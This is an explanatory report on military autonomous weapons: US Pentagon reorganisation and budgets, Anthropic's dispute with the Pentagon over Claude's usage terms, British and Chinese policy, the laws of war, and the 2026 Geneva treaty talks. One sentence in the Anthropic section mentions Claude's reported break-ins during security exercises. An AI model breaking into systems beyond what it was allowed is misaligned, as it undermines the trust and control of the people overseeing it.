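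Records of targeting logic would help investigators, who still need Maven's logs to explain the strike on the school in Minab. A missile destroys its computer on impact, so it would have to transmit its records beforehand or leave part of them with the launching aircraft. For a trained recogniser, the useful records are probably the picture, the score and the software version, because the model's internal numbers don't explain much.

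A squadron that found that wet sensors caused errors in its aircraft could use the draft's repository of failures and near misses to warn other squadrons before they crashed too.

The draft banned the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It didn't ban AI from nuclear targeting, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed doing in a separate bill on 2 June. It also didn't cover warning systems, where the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began.

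The same draft also supported autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, was shorter and left more to the Pentagon, but told it to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. NOTUS quotes Horowitz as seeing an opportunity for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final act.

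The House Armed Services Committee released that final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), and both chambers still had to vote on it. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a section on the availability of the Pentagon test office's annual reports, which the office had taken offline, and another that sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The Senate committee's June rules were only a proposal and need to be checked against the final text before anyone treats them as law.

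### From Replicator to a new command

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. The Pentagon then moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command.

The new group's budget was reportedly $225 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion, some 240 times as much, but Congress decides how much the group gets. McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, reported in August that three of the four main defence committees had marked up the wider budget.

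In a memo around the start of July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, who would report directly to the department's top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Senators had meanwhile proposed a new command for robotic warfare, led by a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

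On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the country's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the joint headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular job. The stated aim was to fix a buying system that can't keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Each armed service will also set up its own branch of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

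Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Special Operations Command already has such powers and can buy its own equipment. The closest thing to a timetable is a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes:

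| Date | What the Pentagon plans to do |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the proposed buying powers with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president its choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for initial operations |

Congress must change the law to create a new combatant command of this kind. If it doesn't, Hegseth would delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. That might let the command start work, but with less independence than he wants.

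The mission statement quoted by Vincent mentions speed, scale and cost but not testing. The omission alone isn't alarming, since mission statements are short and the directive applies to combatant commands too. But the command would help build the weapons and press for their wider use, so it would have strong reasons to consider them ready. The independence of the senior reviewers and the test office therefore matters more, but the Pentagon cut the test office heavily in 2025.

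Having one buyer could also make weapons safer. A single command could require the same test records from every supplier, keep one list of failures and stop all launches of a faulty drone at once. But it might also buy the same software for every service, and their weapons would then all have the same faults.

Much of the money for weapons that find their own targets is spent outside these new organisations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes $1.5 billion for more LRASMs and extended-range JASSMs under existing contracts. The Air Force is buying its collaborative combat aircraft through its own programme, and the November memo doesn't settle how much of that work would move to the new command.

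### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how armed forces use its software. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers using Claude, but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion, which describes these terms.

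On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The company's argument about weapons was mostly that AI wasn't reliable enough. In a statement that day, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but argued that today's AI models couldn't run them reliably enough. Anthropic's September findings on Claude's break-ins during security exercises give that argument some support, although they didn't involve weapons.

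The Pentagon held that elected governments and military commanders, not contractors, should decide how to use a weapon within the law. A spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was more about who sets the limit than about any planned weapon. The Pentagon also worried that a unit in the middle of a battle could be left waiting for a supplier to decide whether the mission fits its terms. NSPM-11 later turned that concern into policy. The memorandum requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or change it without the government's approval.

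"Any lawful use" does little to restrict autonomous weapons, because American law contains no general ban on them. The main limits come from the Pentagon's own directive. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, published a clause that bars its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive doesn't require human control of every attack, and the Pentagon could rewrite it to require less. Anthropic's ban would have stayed the same even if the Pentagon changed its policy.

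But the ban apparently didn't cover decision support systems, so Claude's reported work inside Maven was probably within the company's terms.

Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell on 2 September. The Arms Control Association called the Pentagon's measures "unprecedented coercive actions".

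Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two separate cases. In March, a federal judge in California sided with the company and temporarily blocked some of them. In the other case, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the company's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by that law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson dissented and that Anthropic was considering its options.

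The exclusion still stood in mid-October. The ruling was about the government's power to exclude a supplier and didn't settle whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon. But the ruling does make it riskier for other companies to insist on their own limits. NSPM-11 adds to that risk by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

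### British and Chinese policy

Britain's policy resembles the American one. A 2022 Ministry of Defence paper calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so Britain doesn't require a human in the loop either. The paper is firmer than Directive 3000.09 in ruling out weapons that select and attack targets without such involvement. But both policies use the word "appropriate" without specifying how much human involvement is enough. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined to adopt one.

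In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence added detailed internal rules for all military AI that require each major part of the organisation to name a senior officer responsible for its AI. Britain has no public equivalent of the American system in which named officials review autonomous weapons twice. Its 2025 defence review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network that would connect sensors to whichever weapon is best placed to strike. Software in that network could end up choosing targets even if none of the weapons did.

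China appears to have published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders know much less about who approves its weapons. The best public evidence is in papers by its diplomats. A 2018 paper lists five features of the weapons it considers unacceptable: they are lethal, work without human intervention throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond human expectations. A 2022 paper puts weapons that stay under human control in a separate, acceptable category.

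Few if any real weapons have all five features. A V2U without a radio may be impossible to stop, but there is no sign that it learns in flight. An abort button would take a weapon out of the unacceptable group, even if its software chose every target and the crew never pressed the button. China could therefore keep to its stated position and still field most of the weapons that American officials would have to review. In its 2019 defence white paper, China expected war to depend more and more on intelligent machines, which gives it a reason to field these weapons.

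## International law and the treaty talks

The laws of war already apply to every attack, whether a person or a program picks the target. A government can't change them by itself, though it can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon is doing. Governments disagree about whether the existing laws are enough, and in November 2026 a conference in Geneva ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty.

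### What the law requires of an attacker

The main written rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but they accept its central rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Civilians are protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are also protected. An attack is indiscriminate, and therefore illegal, if the attacker does not or cannot direct it at a specific military objective, even if it happens to hit one.

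The rule of proportionality makes an attack on a lawful target illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio, so commanders have to judge each case.

Attackers must also take precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. A central legal question about the school in Minab is whether planners did everything feasible to check a record that was years out of date.

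### A road that changes in half an hour

Suppose a bomber crew learns from a surveillance drone that six enemy tanks are on a road with no civilians nearby. The crew releases a missile that will fly for 30 minutes, search a stretch of the road and attack any tank it recognises.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would class the tanks as military objectives "by nature". They remain lawful targets whether moving or parked. A bus that the enemy has borrowed to carry soldiers is a military objective only while it is used that way. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of such a bus returning to civilian service before the strike. A missile programmed to look for that type of bus would recognise it whether it carried soldiers or schoolchildren.

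| Question | What the crew can judge before release | What may change before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target military? | A tank is; a bus carrying soldiers is for now | Little for the tank; the bus may become civilian again |
| Can the missile tell it from other objects there? | Test results and the usual traffic suggest an answer | Fog may form, or refugees may arrive in unfamiliar vehicles |
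| Would civilian harm be excessive? | The crew can estimate the harm and the military gain | Civilians may gather near a tank, or a ceasefire may remove the gain |
| Has anyone surrendered? | Only up to the moment of release | Soldiers may surrender at any time |

Limiting a missile's search time makes these judgements more likely to stay correct. If an average of two civilian buses an hour enter the area at random times, the chance that at least one enters during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−2*t*). This chance is 15 per cent for a five-minute search, 28 per cent for ten minutes and 86 per cent for an hour. The missile might mistake a bus for a tank, or correctly attack a tank with a bus beside it.

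The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that commanders who activate an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any time while it is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC reasons that people have to make the legal judgements, and no person takes part in selecting the target after activation. It therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation, but acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this.

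Like the weapon in the example, artillery shells and many cruise missiles can't be recalled, and the law has never demanded certainty about where a bus will be. The example differs because its crew has to know enough about a whole stretch of road, whereas a crew that aims a cruise missile at a bridge knows where it should explode and can study that one place. A smaller area and a shorter search would make the two cases more alike.

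If the data link works and someone sees refugees on the road, the duty to call off the attack applies as usual. If the link is down, nobody can call it off. That doesn't make the launch illegal, but the commander chose a weapon that might lose contact. The duty to take precautions could have required waiting for a newer picture, or using a weapon with a more reliable link, if doing so was feasible and would have reduced the danger to civilians.

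### When a legal review goes out of date

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy. A state's own lawyers do the review, and Article 36 doesn't require them to publish the result or show it to anyone abroad. Commanders can still use a weapon illegally after it passes review.

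Lawyers approve a weapon based on facts about it that a software update can change. Suppose they approve an anti-ship missile because its target library contains only warships and tests show that it rarely mistakes merchant ships for them. An update then adds a type of fishing trawler that the enemy has been using to lay mines. The missile may recognise this type of trawler perfectly, but many of the trawlers could be ordinary fishing boats. The missile might still pass every technical test even though the legal reasoning behind its approval no longer holds.

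Retraining that raises the false-alarm rate could also undermine the review. Article 36 sets no threshold for how large a change must be to require a new review. Lawyers could list the facts they relied on, such as the target types, regions, error rates and software version, so that engineers would know which changes to send back to them.

The ICRC sees a more basic problem in weapons that keep learning after activation. If learning changes what such a weapon will attack, it may no longer behave as it did when lawyers reviewed it. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Ordinary recognisers avoid this problem because their internal numbers stay fixed between updates.

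### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the missile on the road destroys a bus and kills 20 passengers. Investigators find that the commander chose a quiet road and relied on approved test results. The programmers followed good practice, and the manufacturer had disclosed the error rate.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*, that nobody can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that selects its own targets. The programmers warned of the weapon's limits, the commander didn't control which target it selected, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

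Criminal law gives this argument some support. War crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness, and a careful commander has neither. Under command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but software can't commit a crime. Suing the manufacturer may not work either. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a military contractor is generally protected if it followed the government's specifications and warned of dangers it knew about.

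The ICRC starts from the premise that people always make the decision to launch, so they remain accountable for whether the attack is lawful. On this view, a commander who can't foresee what a weapon might hit shouldn't launch it, and can't use its unpredictability as an excuse afterwards.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) supports both sides of this debate. It describes a "legal attribution gap" for AI agents, which it defines to include autonomous weapons, and calls for each system to be registered to an identified person or organisation. But it also argues from civil law that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of using it, so whoever deploys it can't use its unexpected behaviour as a defence. A register would help investigators find out who was in charge of a weapon, but it wouldn't settle what that person owes victims' families if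 everyone acted reasonably.

States can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. But if everyone took all feasible precautions, the deaths on the bus may count as a lawful accident rather than a violation, in which case the state owes nothing. It can still choose to pay. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner.

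Existing law therefore covers reckless launches reasonably well, at least on paper. It does much less about harm that occurs even when everyone has been careful. An ordinary bomb can cause such harm if its tail fin jams, but autonomous weapons could make it more frequent and more predictable. If a weapon attacks a wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, an army that makes 10,000 attacks with it should expect about ten wrong ones. These can happen without any commander being careless, but some official approved the weapon knowing the error rate. Making that official answer publicly for the decision, and compensating victims without requiring proof of fault, would close more of this gap in the law than looking for someone to prosecute.

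### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. It would restrict all others in several ways:

- they could attack only objects that are military by nature
- users would have to limit the area, the duration and the scale of the attack
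- users could activate them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- people would have to supervise them and be able to step in or switch them off, with self-destruction where necessary

A ship's automatic gun firing at missiles on the open sea would probably comply, but the quadcopters reportedly sent to attack whatever they found near Bakhmut would not. The Russian V2U would also have trouble complying, because its reported target list includes "vehicle" and "locomotive", which can both describe civilian objects, and because its later models have no link that would let an operator supervise them.

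The ban on targeting people is the most contested part. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and an army short of troops may badly want drones that can stop an infantry assault when the radio is jammed. The ICRC answers that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one preparing to fire it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as a surrender and others as a request to talk. The ban concerns what triggers the weapon, so it would still allow an attack on a tank with people inside.

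The other ban could be strict or loose, depending on what "sufficiently" means. If the treaty required engineers to explain a trained recogniser's internal numbers, it would outlaw nearly all weapons that use one. If well-documented error rates for a particular setting were enough, many of these weapons could be allowed, and states would then argue about the tests.

The ICRC says its proposed limits mostly match current practice, in which armed forces use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually under supervision and away from civilians. This describes older defensive systems well, but it is less accurate for the newest drones in Ukraine. The ICRC also points to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before the lasers were in wide use. Armies had much less to lose by giving up those lasers than they would by limiting autonomous weapons. States can also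 leave a weapons ban after joining it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

### From a draft definition to Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

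Morales (2026) reported in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* that the convention's expert group reached a preliminary agreement in early September 2026 on how to define lethal autonomous weapons. Earlier drafts described them as a combination of weapons and other technology that can select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, which is close to the American definition. A shared definition would make it harder for a government to claim that its weapons don't count.

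The rules attached to the definition were weaker than the ICRC wanted. The July draft did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC still considered that draft a good enough basis for negotiations, but the group weakened the text further before adopting it.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian ambassador then suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028. The review conference opened on 16 November and ran past its planned end into the early hours of 21 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold, who supports a treaty, traces how the wording changed.

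| When | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate, with a draft protocol due by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| That night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

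Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The expert group now has until 2028 to draft the instrument, and the parties will decide only then whether it should be binding.

Supporters of a treaty had a clear majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 by the campaign's own count midway through the conference, although Jurist, a legal news service, describes these states as "supporting or open to" negotiations. They argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions and that weapons are reaching the battlefield faster than governments are agreeing on rules. The ICRC (2026) adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

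Russia holds that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against defence needs. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines and proposed five more years of talks about them. In a 2018 paper, American diplomats argued that autonomy could reduce civilian deaths, for example through more accurate weapons and mines that switch themselves off. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

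Compliance with any treaty would be very hard to check, since a drone's appearance doesn't show whether it waits for approval. Inspectors would need access to code and mission records that armed forces guard closely. This weakens the case for a treaty, but one could still be useful because investigators can examine captured drones, as they have in Ukraine, and many armies would follow a clear rule without inspections.

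The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss description is fair in one respect, because the experts now have to produce an instrument. But any party can still block its adoption or insist that it be voluntary.

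### The General Assembly and other routes

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and the five against were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. A year earlier, 156 states had backed a resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, according to Asia Times. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December, and no result for the 2026 text had been reported by early that month.

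These votes are not binding. The 163 states voted for a resolution that used the word "instrument", which could mean voluntary guidelines rather than a treaty. Only five states voted no, so several governments that reportedly resisted binding rules in Geneva must have voted for it, abstained or stayed away.

The Assembly could go further and call a conference to write a treaty by majority vote. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on its text in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the CCW could also hold a negotiating conference open to all states if at least 65 of its 128 parties agree. The 98 supporters would be more than enough if most of them are parties and all were willing to act without the United States and Russia, but the supporters' concessions in Geneva suggest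 that some are not. States could also negotiate entirely outside the UN, as they did for the landmine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

A treaty reached in any of these ways would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel, whose weapons are among those that matter most, could stay out. The treaty might still affect them indirectly. The United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, but when Textron announced the end of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon in 2016, it said the political climate had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. Such pressure works best on exports and on companies that care about their reputation. It would probably do little to stop a government at war from putting a cheap computer into a plywood drone.
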